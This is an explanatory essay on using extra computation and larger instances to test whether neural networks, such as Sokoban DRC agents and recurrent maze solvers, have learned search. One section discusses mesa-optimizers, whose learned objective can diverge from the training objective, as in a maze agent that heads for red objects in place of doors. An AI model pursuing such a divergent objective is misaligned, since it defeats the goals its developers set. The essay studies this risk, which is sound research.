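# Extra computation and harder instances as behavioral tests for learned search

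## What the two tests measure and why they might reveal search

A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the function gives good outputs on a set of examples. Training doesn't specify how the network should compute those outputs. A network that finds routes through mazes may have memorized many maze patterns and their solutions, or it may work out each route afresh, perhaps by comparing possible routes. Its answers on mazes like those in its training data may not show which method it uses.

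Researchers use two behavioral tests to tell such cases apart. The extra-computation test gives a trained network more steps on the same input and checks whether it performs better. The extrapolation test runs a trained network on instances larger or harder than any in its training data. A person who works out an answer instead of remembering it usually benefits from more time and can handle a larger version of the problem, so a network that passes both tests appears to work out its answers too. It is much less clear that the network compares alternatives as it does so.

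### Three hypotheses

A network that solves puzzles that were not in its training data might be using lookup, iteration without search, or search. In lookup, the network maps an input to an answer by stored associations, without working through intermediate steps for that instance. The associations need not cover whole puzzles, since a network might store thousands of local patterns and blend the responses that go with them. In iteration without search, the network repeats a step that moves toward the answer and never compares alternative candidates, as when adding two long numbers column by column. In search, the network generates several partial or complete candidate plans or solutions, evaluates them, and selects among them.

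This account of search follows *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), which studies an agent for a box-pushing puzzle game and distinguishes plans from search algorithms. The paper defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network "causally represents" a plan if a simple model, such as a logistic regression, can read the future actions out of the network's internal state accurately enough, and if editing that state changes the actions to match. Search is a decision process that generates multiple plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks the one with the highest value. The plans may be fragments, and the evaluation may rely on rough heuristics.

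A network can have a plan without having searched for one. It might hold a complete route in its activations and follow it, but have retrieved that route from stored associations or built it one cell at a time without considering alternatives.

### One maze, three predictions

For example, a T-shaped maze could have ten open cells. From the start at the foot, the path passes through one cell and reaches a junction. The left arm runs three cells and ends at a wall, while the right arm runs three cells and then reaches the goal.

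If the network works by lookup, the arrangement of walls triggers a stored answer. Running the network for more steps does not improve that answer, and may disturb one that was already right. If both arms are much longer than any in training, no stored pattern fits the whole maze. The network may still get some large mazes right because they happen to resemble small ones, but running it longer should not increase the share it gets right.

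Dead-end filling is a good model of iteration without search. It repeatedly blocks every open cell that has only one open neighbor, except the start and the goal. Three rounds block the left arm one cell at a time, from its dead end back to the junction, and the seven cells that remain are the solution. A network that stops after two rounds still has one wrong cell in its answer, which a third round removes. If the left arm had twelve cells, the same rule would need twelve rounds.

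A network that searches might extend a candidate path from the start by one cell per step and split it in two at the junction. After four steps, it has two candidates of equal length and no reason to prefer either. After six, the right-hand candidate has reached the goal and the other has hit a wall, so the network can choose between them. The same procedure solves bigger mazes in more steps.

| Hypothesis | More steps, same maze | Larger maze, same steps | Larger maze, more steps |
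|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | No gain | Mostly wrong | Still mostly wrong |
| Iteration without search | Gain until the answer settles | Unfinished answer | Solved |
| Search | Gain until one candidate wins | Choice made too early | Solved |

The lower two rows show the same pattern of success and failure, so both tests separate lookup from iteration and search, but neither, in this plain form, separates iteration from search. The number of steps could in principle distinguish those two. If the right arm is ten cells longer, dead-end filling still takes three rounds, while the forward search takes sixteen steps. If the left arm is ten cells longer instead, filling takes thirteen rounds, while the search still takes six steps. But this comparison needs a specific alternative to search, and it assumes that each step of the network advances the procedure by one cell, which a block of several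 layers need not do.

*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) separates harder instances of a fixed size from larger instances. A nine-by-nine Sudoku with more blanks needs more rounds of a reference solving algorithm, so extra iterations supply the additional computation. Success on a larger input depends instead on whether the network's repeated operation works the same way regardless of input size. A network with a sound step-by-step method could therefore fail on large mazes for a reason that has little to do with the method.

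### Networks that can run for longer

The extra-computation test needs a network whose number of steps an experimenter can change, and most networks do not allow it. In an ordinary feed-forward network each layer has its own weights and its own place in the sequence. With h₀ for the encoded input, four layers compute

h₄ = f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(h₀)))).

A fifth step would need a function f₅, which training never produced. An experimenter could apply f₄ a second time, but training fitted f₄ to inputs from f₃, not to its own outputs. The standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, has the same limit because it applies each block only once per pass.

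A weight-tied recurrent network applies one block of layers repeatedly:

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, x),

where x is the encoded puzzle, which some designs supply again at every step. Four steps apply f four times, and forty steps apply the same f forty times with no new weights. Mohamud and Ravanelli (2026), in *Random Recursive Models*, set out this contrast and then tested a variant that draws each step at random from a small pool of layers. Their maze network had two layers and trained with 16 applications. It solved 82.9% of test mazes at that setting and 87.1% with 24 applications, without retraining. They also found that accuracy can fall when the number of steps goes far beyond the number in training. The basic design is decades old; *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) traces it to networks that Almeida and Pineda described in 1987, which received a constant input at every step until their state stopped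 changing.

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) compared recurrent and feed-forward networks of equal effective depth, the total number of layers an input passes through. The recurrent networks repeated a block of four layers. In the version for bit strings, one layer came before the block and three after it, so ten iterations gave 1 + 4 × 10 + 3 = 44 layers. The control was a 44-layer feed-forward network, which during training differed from the recurrent one only in not sharing weights. The researchers trained recurrent networks on small puzzles with few iterations and tested them on larger ones with more, a setup now known as a deep thinking network. They hoped these networks would learn a method for solving the puzzles, where others might memorize a mapping.

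Schwarzschild and colleagues also noted that, because a weight-tied network runs the same block at every step, training favors weights that make some progress toward the solution each time. This makes such networks convenient for the test, but it also biases them toward iteration from the start. If a weight-tied network improves with extra steps, that is good evidence that training found a reusable step, but little evidence about whether the step involves candidates.

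A deep feed-forward network can carry out several rounds of a procedure across its layers, so a fixed number of layers does not rule out iteration or search. NicholasKees and janus (2022) note in *Searching for Search* that a transformer's layers cap the number of serial steps behind each prediction, and that the network must learn any repeated subroutine separately at every depth where it uses it. Researchers cannot apply the simple form of the extra-computation test to a fixed-depth network, whether or not it searches.

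An experimenter can also give extra computation to a game agent with memory by showing it the same observation several times and discarding the actions it outputs. Taufeeque and colleagues call these time steps "thinking steps". This works because the agent's internal state carries over from one step to the next while the game stays paused.

### Judging planning by its effects

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) give the fullest argument for relying on behavior in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. At DeepMind, they trained a recurrent convolutional agent, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), from reward alone, without giving it a planning algorithm or a model of how the game responds to moves. Under many definitions such an agent cannot plan, because planning requires explicit deliberation with a model. Guez and colleagues objected that these definitions emphasize the mechanism, looking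 ahead, over its effect, foresight. They asked how we should describe a deep network that has learned from examples to emulate a planning process almost perfectly. If its decisions match the planner's, a definition that excludes it seems to be based on something other than planning ability.

So they proposed to treat planning as a property of an agent's interactions, and they named three properties that a planning agent should have:

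- It should generalize across a combinatorial space of situations. A simple function will struggle to predict the value of every chess position, but a planner can explore around the position in front of it and compute a prediction on the spot.
- It should learn from relatively little data. The rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every position, and a planner can derive the second from the first.
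- It should make good use of additional thinking time, above all where a wrong move is irreversible.

The argument for search is strongest when an agent covers an enormous space of levels, does so after modest training, and improves when it has longer to run. A large store of patterns might generalize over a fairly wide range of levels, but learning the patterns takes a great deal of data, and running for longer doesn't improve them. NicholasKees and janus describe search as a compressed form of a more complicated policy. A short program that looks at the consequences of moves could, in principle, arrive at the same moves as a much longer book of chess openings. An agent that meets all three conditions behaves as if it had the short program. The DRC did improve with more time, by about 5% on medium-difficulty Sokoban levels.

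This argument is good against lookup but much weaker against iteration without search, because it reasons from planning to the three properties, while the tests require inferring planning from those properties. Dead-end filling does not search, yet it has all three. It solves any maze without loops, its rule is simple enough that a few examples might teach it, and it needs time to finish. How much a positive result should raise confidence in search therefore depends on how often networks that do not search would also produce it. There can also be planning without the third property. A network that copies the decisions of a planner with a fixed time budget could match that planner move for move and gain nothing from extra steps, but it would still count as planning under the emulator thought experiment.

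### Definitions that require a mechanism

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its input-output behavior. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because the human who designed it did the searching and the cap itself does none.

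Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They drop the usual requirement of an explicit model of the environment, and argue that their definition still agrees closely with those in classical AI and neuroscience. They accept that the DRC behaves like a planner, but point out that other mechanisms might produce the same behavior in the environments researchers have studied. Their definition is slightly looser than that of Taufeeque and colleagues. An agent that forms one plan, notices a flaw and repairs it could count as planning, while search in the stricter sense requires choosing between competing plans.

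None of these definitions gives a sharp boundary. In the clear cases, as NicholasKees and janus observe, search generates candidates, evaluates them and refines the set. People often reason about constraints instead, and a single constraint can eliminate a vast number of solutions without anyone listing them. Dead-end filling could count as this kind of search, since each blocked cell eliminates every route through it. It isn't search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it, because it never represents one route as an alternative to another. Their definition seems more useful, since one that included every process of narrowing down would also include an image classifier. *searching for searching for search*, a post mostly written in 2022, calls the hunt for search inside networks so conceptually fraught that it may not be worth pursuing.

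### Why the mechanism matters

Interest in search comes largely from AI safety research. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that itself performs optimization a mesa-optimizer, and the procedure that trains it the base optimizer. The base objective is the criterion used in training, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses to rank its own options. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training, so the two can differ.

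Their example is again a maze. During training every door is red and the agent earns a reward for reaching a door, so the objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" fit the training data equally well. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects. In that case, its navigation skill has generalized without the intended objective. An extrapolation test would not detect this if the doors in the larger mazes were still red, because an agent with either objective would pass.

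If a network does search, its evaluation step has to apply some criterion, which researchers can hope to find and read. A network that fills dead ends does not compare options, so it may contain no separate criterion to find. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but noted in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

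In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguished selection, which tries out explicit candidates and keeps the best, from control, which steers along a single path using feedback, as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile does. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers selection but excludes control, however powerful the controller. Demski thought a controller might still be severely misaligned, though not through treachery it had explicitly planned.

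## Giving a game agent extra thinking steps

The best-known use of the extra-computation test involves Sokoban, a puzzle game on a grid of walls and open floor. The player moves up, down, left or right and must push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the next square is free of walls and other boxes, but the player cannot pull boxes. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

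In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so many mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if that corner is not a target, the player can no longer win, even with many moves left. A box on a target can also make a level unsolvable if it blocks the way to another target. A few steps of computation before a push can therefore help more than any number after it. Sokoban also belongs to a class of problems, called PSPACE-complete, for which nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

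Agents learn the game from rewards. Guez and colleagues gave 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a penalty of 0.01 for each time step. Taufeeque and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1 per step. An attempt ends when the agent solves the level or after about 120 steps.

### The DRC architecture

The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM builds on the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory. An ordinary LSTM stores its memory as one list of numbers, while a ConvLSTM keeps a separate list for each square of the board and updates each list from the square's neighborhood, using the same weights everywhere.

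A DRC(D,N) stacks D of these layers, each with its own weights, and runs the whole stack N times per time step. One run of the stack is called a tick. With sₜ for the memory of all the layers at time step t, and iₜ for the encoded board, the computation is

sₜ,₀ = sₜ₋₁

sₜ,ₙ = f(sₜ,ₙ₋₁, iₜ) for n = 1, …, N

sₜ = sₜ,N.

After the last tick, a small output network turns the memory into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. Most experiments use the DRC(3,3), which applies nine layers in sequence before each move. Each thinking step adds three ticks, so six steps add 18 ticks, or 54 layer applications.

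Such a network might need several ticks because each layer uses filters three squares wide, so detailed information travels only one square per layer. A shortcut takes the average and the maximum of each layer's memory over the whole board and sends them to every square at the next tick. This spreads a rough summary quickly but does not preserve where things are. A network that traces a winding route for a box would probably still have to do it piece by piece, whether or not it compares that route with others.

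### The procedure and its results

The experimenter trains an agent, freezes its weights and counts how many test levels it solves. The agent then plays the same levels again, but for the first k steps of each level, the experimenter replaces the agent's chosen move with a no-op, an action that leaves the board unchanged. After these thinking steps the agent plays normally, and the experimenter compares the two counts.

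Guez and colleagues gave five DRC networks up to 10 extra thinking steps and tested each on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels. The networks had trained only on easier levels. With the extra steps, the DRC's performance improved by about 5%, while a fully connected LSTM showed no such improvement.

The LSTM did not improve when given the same number of extra steps, so a delay at the start does not raise the score by itself. But the LSTM is a weak control, because it may have learned little that more steps could improve. Even a larger LSTM than the one in this test solved only 74% of the easier levels after a billion training steps, compared with 99% for the DRC(3,3). The comparison suggests that memory alone isn't enough to benefit from extra steps, but it doesn't show which other feature of the DRC matters.

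Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps and got a similar result. Without thinking steps, the agent solved 76.6% of medium levels. Six thinking steps let it solve an extra 4.7%, and the success rate fell slightly as the number of steps rose to 16. If the gain is in percentage points, the agent failed about a fifth fewer levels with six steps than with none. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of a DRC, gives the same 4.7% gain for showing the network the first board ten times, instead of the six steps in the original account.

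The leveling-off fits either an iterative procedure that has settled on an answer or a search that has run out of candidates it can represent. It would be more surprising in a search that could keep considering new plans, since about a fifth of the levels were still unsolved.

Bush and colleagues replicated the effect with an agent that receives a symbolic description of the board instead of an image. They trained it for 250 million steps and gave it between zero and five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels. It solved more levels in both sets when it had thinking steps.

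They also tested two agents that each apply nine layers per time step. The DRC(9,1) runs nine different layers once, while the DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times. After 100 million training steps, five thinking steps raised the share of medium levels solved by 5.3% for the DRC(9,1) and by 0.8% for the DRC(1,9). So an agent does not need repeated ticks within a time step to benefit from thinking steps. It is less clear why the DRC(1,9) gained so little. It may have finished most of its useful repetition before its first move, or its single layer may have learned a poorer method. It was the weaker player, solving 84.9% of unseen easier levels compared with 94.2% for the DRC(9,1).

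The ability to use extra thinking steps appears early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues measured it as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none, and found that most of the effect had appeared by 70 million training steps. The agent was still mediocre then, and even at 100 million training steps it solved only 47.9% of medium levels, well below its final rate. With further training, the benefit kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. They suggest that the agent learned better heuristics for medium levels, perhaps including when to take more time. A more mundane explanation is that the agent now solved more medium levels without extra steps, so there were fewer left for the extra steps to help with.

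### Levels lost by pushing too early

Thinking steps help more on some levels than on others. Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by the number of thinking steps at which the agent first solved them, and used a conventional solver to find the shortest solution to each level. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. A DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, also solved more levels when given thinking steps, but the solutions to these additional levels did not get longer as the number of steps increased.

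The researchers then looked at levels the DRC(3,3) solved with six thinking steps but failed without any. On average, it put the first box on a target about four steps earlier in the failed attempts than in the successful ones. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the same work, reports that with thinking steps the agent placed the first three boxes later and the fourth sooner. The result for the fourth box means little, because the agent failed all of these levels without thinking steps, so at least one box was never properly in place. The delay in the first three is more informative. A forum version of the summary describes the network as greedy by default, meaning it takes nearby rewards at the expense of later ones.

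Without thinking steps, the agent starts one medium level by pushing box C one square to the right. When it tries to bring box A to its target, it blocks box B's route, and the level can no longer be solved. After six thinking steps, it delivers box A first, which leaves room for the other boxes.

The reward scheme encourages the agent to be greedy. During training, rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.97 per step, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83 at the start if it comes after six steps and 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74 if it comes after ten. Placing a box four steps sooner therefore gains about 0.1. The reward of 10 for finishing is worth about 4 if it comes after 30 steps. By this rough calculation, which ignores the other boxes, an early push is worthwhile if it raises the chance of ruining the level by less than about 2.4 percentage points. Pushing early could be sensible on most training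 levels and still fail on difficult ones.

Thinking steps might help only because they keep the agent from acting before its memory has encoded the board. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that this explains some of the gain, but argue that in many levels the extra steps must have led to a better solution, because even without them the agent takes more than six steps, on average, to place its first box. This argument isn't decisive, because the average could be above six even if the agent often made levels unsolvable in its first few moves, and a push can make a level unsolvable well before any box reaches a target. A solver could find the move at which each failed attempt became unsolvable. If most of those moves came after the sixth step, the case for better planning would be much stronger.

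Extra thinking steps can also make the agent play worse. In another medium level, the agent with thinking steps delivered the boxes in a poor order and had to backtrack, though it still solved the level. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a level in a public collection that the agent solved with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more.

### Pacing

A trained DRC sometimes walks in a cycle, returning to where it was without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that the agent learned it to get more computation before committing to a push, even though every step reduces its reward and the board is the same afterward. On the medium levels, they recorded 13,702 cycles after merging overlapping ones. Most began in the first five steps of a level, when a bad push can do the most harm.

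If cycles give the agent computation it needs, then forced thinking steps should make them unnecessary. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, when the agent was about to begin a cycle of N steps, the researchers made it stand still for N steps instead. In at least 60% of cases, its path then matched the one it had taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps. That is a long match, since the median solution in the training levels takes 30 steps. In 82.4% of cases, the agent started no new cycle in the N steps after standing still. This is fairly good evidence that most cycles mattered because of the time they took, not the change of position.

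The agent's internal plan provides further evidence. The researchers trained a probe, a simple model that reads a chosen quantity from the network's activations, to predict which way each box would move. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of predicted moves that are correct with the share of actual moves that the probe finds. On hard levels, the score was 51.1% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68.1% at the same time step in attempts where the agent was not pacing. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points outside them. The plan also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37.

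So the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and its plan improves while it does. The faster improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a plan that starts out worse has more room to improve, and the researchers matched cycles with other steps by time but not by the initial quality of the plan. The low score at the start of cycles supports their account better, because it links pacing to the situations where computation would be most useful.

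The original agent had no action for doing nothing, so it could delay only by moving. The researchers also trained new agents with a no-op action that carried a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 per step, while the penalty for a move was always 0.1. Agents used the no-op more when its penalty was smaller, and the total number of steps spent on cycles and no-ops stayed roughly constant. If the cycles were accidental, we would not expect no-ops to replace them in this way. However, the share of medium levels these agents solved varied between 60% and 70%, a difference about twice the size of the thinking-step gain. The researchers treat this performance as similar, but the difference leaves some doubt about whether the agents differed only in how they waited.

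Some cycles are surely accidents. An agent that has made a level unsolvable also walks in circles until time runs out, so the researchers excluded cycles after the last box placement. The network also doesn't seem to represent whether it is in a cycle. A probe for this reached an F1 score of 31.0%, against 12.8% for always answering yes. The researchers call most cycles "deliberate", but this should probably mean only that training favored delay when the plan was unfinished. An agent could learn to delay without comparing plans, because building a single plan piece by piece also takes time.

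An agent with no added thinking steps may already be giving itself several by pacing, especially on difficult levels, and it gets three more ticks with every ordinary move. The measured gain includes only what forced steps add to this, so it may understate how much the agent depends on extra computation.

### Choosing the test conditions

Most experiments insert thinking steps at the start, before the agent can make a wrong push and at a point that every level shares. But the agent's memory is also emptiest then, so a gain could come from filling it with an accurate picture of the board, which a network might need even if it never planned. An experimenter could separate this effect from planning by inserting the steps later, just before a push, when the agent has already seen the board many times. Experiments that replace a cycle with thinking steps come closer to this, but researchers have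 used them mainly to explain pacing, not to measure how many more levels the agent solves.

Time limits also matter. If forced steps count toward a limit of 120, an agent with 16 of them has 104 left to solve the level, so some of the decline at high numbers of thinking steps could come from lost playing time. If they don't count, thinking steps might help the agent finish within the limit by shortening its route. Taufeeque and colleagues saw them make some routes more direct. It would help to record failures where the agent made the level unsolvable separately from those where it ran out of time, because only the former show premature pushes.

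Easy levels leave little room for improvement. The DRC(3,3) that Taufeeque and colleagues trained solved 99.3% of the easier test levels, so thinking steps could add at most 0.7 percentage points there. Levels far beyond an agent's ability don't show improvement either, because the agent fails them however many thinking steps it gets. The medium levels fall in a useful range, but the way researchers selected them creates another problem.

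### How the test levels were filtered

Guez and colleagues used a random generator to produce the easy levels, which they call unfiltered. To make the medium set, they trained a DRC(1,1) and erased its memory at every time step, so it had to choose each move from the current board alone. This agent solved around 95% of the easy levels. They then generated new levels and kept only those it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they kept 3,332 medium levels that a DRC(3,3) with its memory intact had failed ten times.

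This procedure very likely selects levels where memory helps. An agent without memory might fail a level because the level is too hard for any of these networks, or because solving it takes a computation that spans several time steps. The filter keeps both kinds and removes the large majority of levels, which a single pass can solve. Thinking steps could hardly improve results on the removed levels, so the remaining set has an unusually high share of levels where they might help.

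Memory can also help for a reason that has little to do with thinking longer. An agent that plans from scratch at every move might set off toward one box, then turn back for another, wasting time switching between two good plans. Memory would let it stick to one. A level where this happens would pass the filter, even though extra steps at the start might not help the agent.

The filter does not invalidate the thinking-step result, because the experimenter compares the same agent on the same levels with and without extra steps, and a different network did the filtering. But a gain of about 5% is weak evidence of how much the extra steps help on Sokoban levels in general. At most about one generated level in 20 would have passed the filter. If thinking steps helped only on such levels, a gain of 4.7 percentage points on medium levels would be about 0.24 points on unfiltered levels, or roughly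 one level in 400.

The hard set calls for more care because a network was used to filter its levels. If an experimenter tested that same network, it would start with almost no solved levels to lose, so any disturbance that changed its moves could produce a gain. Taufeeque and colleagues and Bush and colleagues avoided this by training their own agents, though agents with the same design and training levels probably share many failures. It would be fairer to choose difficult levels by a property that does not depend on any network, such as the length of the shortest solution.

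### Counting gains and losses

A rise in the success rate doesn't show how many levels had a different outcome. Because the agent plays the same levels under both conditions, an experimenter can sort them into four groups by whether the agent solved them under each condition. The counts below are invented for two imaginary agents on 1,000 medium levels, but their totals match the success rate and gain that Taufeeque and colleagues reported.

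| Invented counts | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with zero steps and with six | 742 | 663 |
| Gained (solved only with six) | 71 | 150 |
| Lost (solved only with zero) | 24 | 103 |
| Solved with neither | 163 | 84 |
| Total solved with zero steps | 766 | 766 |
| Total solved with six steps | 813 | 813 |

Six extra thinking steps give each agent a net gain of 47 levels. The steps change agent A's outcome on 95 levels, usually for the better. They change agent B's outcome on 253 levels, and two in five of those changes are for the worse. Agent A seems to use the steps to finish something it had left incomplete, while agent B's extra steps seem to lead it to different paths that aren't reliably better.

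Only the levels whose outcomes changed show whether thinking steps help. If the steps made no difference on average, each of agent A's 95 changed levels would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The expected number of gains would be 47.5, with a standard deviation of √95 / 2 ≈ 4.9, so agent A's 71 gains are almost five standard deviations above chance. Agent B's 150 gains are about three standard deviations above the number expected for that agent. This calculation, known as McNemar's test, uses the data better than comparing 76.6% with 81.3% as if they came from unrelated sets of levels.

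The same reasoning applies to small published effects. If Bush and colleagues tested their DRC(1,9) on 1,000 medium levels, as they did their main agent, its 0.8% gain is a net gain of eight levels. Eight gains with no losses would be hard to attribute to chance, but twenty gains and twelve losses would give the same net figure and could easily be chance.

Some changes may have nothing to do with thinking. An agent that draws its moves at random from its output probabilities can win a level on one attempt and lose it on the next. The agent of Bush and colleagues avoids this noise by always taking the most probable move. For an agent that samples its moves, the experimenter can measure the noise by running the zero-step condition twice and counting the levels whose outcome changes. If two such runs of agent A differed on 40 levels, random sampling would be enough to explain a large part of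 its 95 changes.

The number of thinking steps also has to be the same for every level. If an experimenter tries every number from zero to ten and counts a level as solved when any of them works, the total cannot fall below the zero-step total, because levels solved with zero steps still count. Choosing the best-performing number after looking at the results causes a milder form of the same bias, which testing on a fresh set of levels would remove. When five networks each play the same 5,000 levels, the sample size for measuring how consistently training produces an agent that benefits from extra steps is five, because the 25,000 runs are not independent.

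## Running recurrent networks for longer on larger problems

The Sokoban experiments gave an agent more time on levels of a fixed size. With deep thinking networks, an experimenter can increase both the puzzle size and the amount of computation. For example, a network trained on 9×9 mazes with 30 iterations might be tested on a 59×59 maze, first with 30 iterations and then with 1,000. If it fails with 30 and succeeds with 1,000, it has learned a step that still works on much larger mazes when repeated many more times than in training. Experiments since 2021 have produced some very large successes of this kind, mostly on tasks that can be solved without search.

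### The network and its tasks

An embedding p turns the puzzle x into features, a list of numbers for each position in the puzzle. A recurrent block r then updates the features m times, and an output head h turns the result into an answer:

φ₀ = p(x)

φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁) for k = 1, …, m

answer = h(φₘ).

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) kept the 2021 layout of one layer for p, four for r and three for h. Every layer is convolutional and applies the same weights at every position, so the network accepts puzzles of any size and returns an answer of the same size.

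Most experiments use the same three tasks. In prefix sums, the network receives a string of bits and must output a running total that counts only odd and even:

yᵢ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xᵢ) mod 2.

For example, 10010 becomes 11100. A person could solve this by reading from left to right, remembering one bit and flipping it at every 1. There are no alternatives to weigh, so success on longer strings is evidence of iteration but not of search.

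In the maze task, the network must mark every square on the path from start to goal. Maze sizes include walls as well as corridors, so a 9×9 maze has a 5×5 grid of cells. The standard mazes have no loops, so only one path connects the start to the goal.

The chess task uses Lichess puzzles that each have one best move, and the network marks the squares where that move starts and ends. The board is always the same size, so harder puzzles are instead those with higher ratings, which depend on how well human players do on them. Schwarzschild and colleagues warned that these ratings may be a poor guide to how much computation a puzzle needs.

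An answer counts as correct only if every bit is right, so a network can score low even when it gets most bits right. A network that got each bit right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only 0.6% of 512-bit strings.

### The results from 2021

Schwarzschild and colleagues first trained networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on slightly longer ones. With 44 layers, the recurrent networks solved 31% of 40-bit strings and the feed-forward networks solved 25%, so sharing weights alone made little difference. Running the recurrent networks for more iterations raised their accuracy on longer strings above 90%. Feed-forward networks with up to 528 layers never exceeded 53% on 40-bit strings or 27% on 44-bit strings.

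Recurrent networks trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of 13×13 mazes, and more than 70% with five more iterations. On chess, recurrent networks outperformed the feed-forward networks and improved modestly with extra iterations. These scores come from the iteration at which each network was most confident.

Extra iterations did not help on puzzles of the training size, where accuracy on strings and mazes was already above 97%. Testing extra computation only at that size would therefore not have revealed the networks' ability to solve larger problems by running longer. The number of iterations needed also depended on problem size. Networks trained on 44-bit strings with ten iterations could solve every 16-bit test string after four.

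Extra iterations help partly because they let information travel farther. Each layer passes information only one position along, so a four-layer block moves it at most four positions per iteration. The output at the end of a long string cannot depend on the first bit until enough iterations have run. This explains why a network needs more iterations for larger inputs, but not why it gets the right answer once it has them. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared a 68-layer feed-forward network with a recurrent network that had the same reach after 16 iterations, and only the recurrent network did well.

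On prefix sums, the answers after each iteration showed the early bits settling first and the last bits only at the end, much as they would in the left-to-right procedure. In one maze, the output after four iterations showed two routes leaving the start, and by the seventh only the correct path remained. In a chess puzzle, the network marked several squares for a rook and a possible queen check before its output settled on a rook move.

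The output gives each square its own score, and a procedure that removes wrong squares a few at a time would also pass through a stage with two routes left, so these pictures don't establish that the network compares candidates. The prefix-sum pictures are easier to interpret because that task has no candidates to compare.

### Overthinking and how to prevent it

The 2021 networks could reach the right answer and then lose it. The maze network above held the correct path for two iterations before a few pixels flipped. Bansal and colleagues called this decline overthinking and found that it could destroy a network's accuracy even on 48-bit strings and 13×13 mazes, which were only slightly larger than the training puzzles.

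The design suggests two causes. First, the network receives the puzzle only once, through p. After that, the walls of a maze exist only in the features, and small distortions can build up each time r changes them. Second, training evaluates the answer only after exactly m iterations, so the objective doesn't penalize a network for getting worse at iteration m + 1 or for learning a behavior that works only at a particular iteration.

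Recall deals with the loss of the puzzle by supplying it again at every iteration:

φₖ = r([φₖ₋₁, x]).

The square brackets mean that the network stacks the features and the puzzle together. An extra layer merges them, so each iteration now has five layers.

Progressive loss changes the training objective. For each batch of puzzles, the procedure is:

1. Choose a random number n from 0 to m − 1, then a random number k from 1 to m − n.
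2. Run the network for n iterations and treat the resulting features as a given starting point, so that training does not trace errors back through these iterations.
3. Run it for k more iterations and measure the error in its answer, L_prog.
4. Run it separately from the beginning for all m iterations and measure that error, L_full.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce (1 − α)L_full + αL_prog, where α sets the balance between the two errors.

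With m = 30, training on one batch might start from the features after 12 iterations and run seven more, while the next batch starts after three and runs 20. Because the number of iterations varies, training favors a step that improves an unfinished answer and leaves a finished one unchanged. When Bansal and colleagues always set n to zero instead of choosing the starting point at random, accuracy on 512-bit strings averaged 90.3%, compared with 97.1% for the full procedure.

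Progressive loss comes close to training a network to pass the extra-computation test. It rewards good answers after many different numbers of iterations, so steady improvement over the first 30 iterations is expected. Performance after several hundred is much better evidence of learned search, because training never runs the network for that long.

### From small puzzles to very large ones

Bansal and colleagues trained networks with each combination of the two changes. They trained on 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes and the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles, with at most 30 iterations. The table gives the highest average accuracy at any number of iterations.

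| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Next 100,000 chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Recurrent, progressive loss | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Recurrent, recall | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Recurrent, both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

These averages exclude networks that did not reach 99% accuracy on their training data, including one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks. They therefore show how well the method performs when training succeeds.

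Recall made the largest difference on strings and mazes. Progressive loss added little to the final accuracy on strings but roughly halved the number of iterations needed to reach it, from 466 to 237. The last bit of the answer depends on the first input bit, 511 positions away. If each layer moves information one position, 30 iterations and the four other layers cover only 154 positions, so even an ideal network of this design would need at least 102 iterations.

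The researchers then tried 100 mazes of 201×201, and the network solved 74 of them. On another 20, it got one pixel wrong out of 166,464, and it never got more than seven wrong on any maze. Each run used 2,000 iterations, equivalent to 10,004 layers. The researchers also show an 801×801 maze that the network solved in 20,000 iterations.

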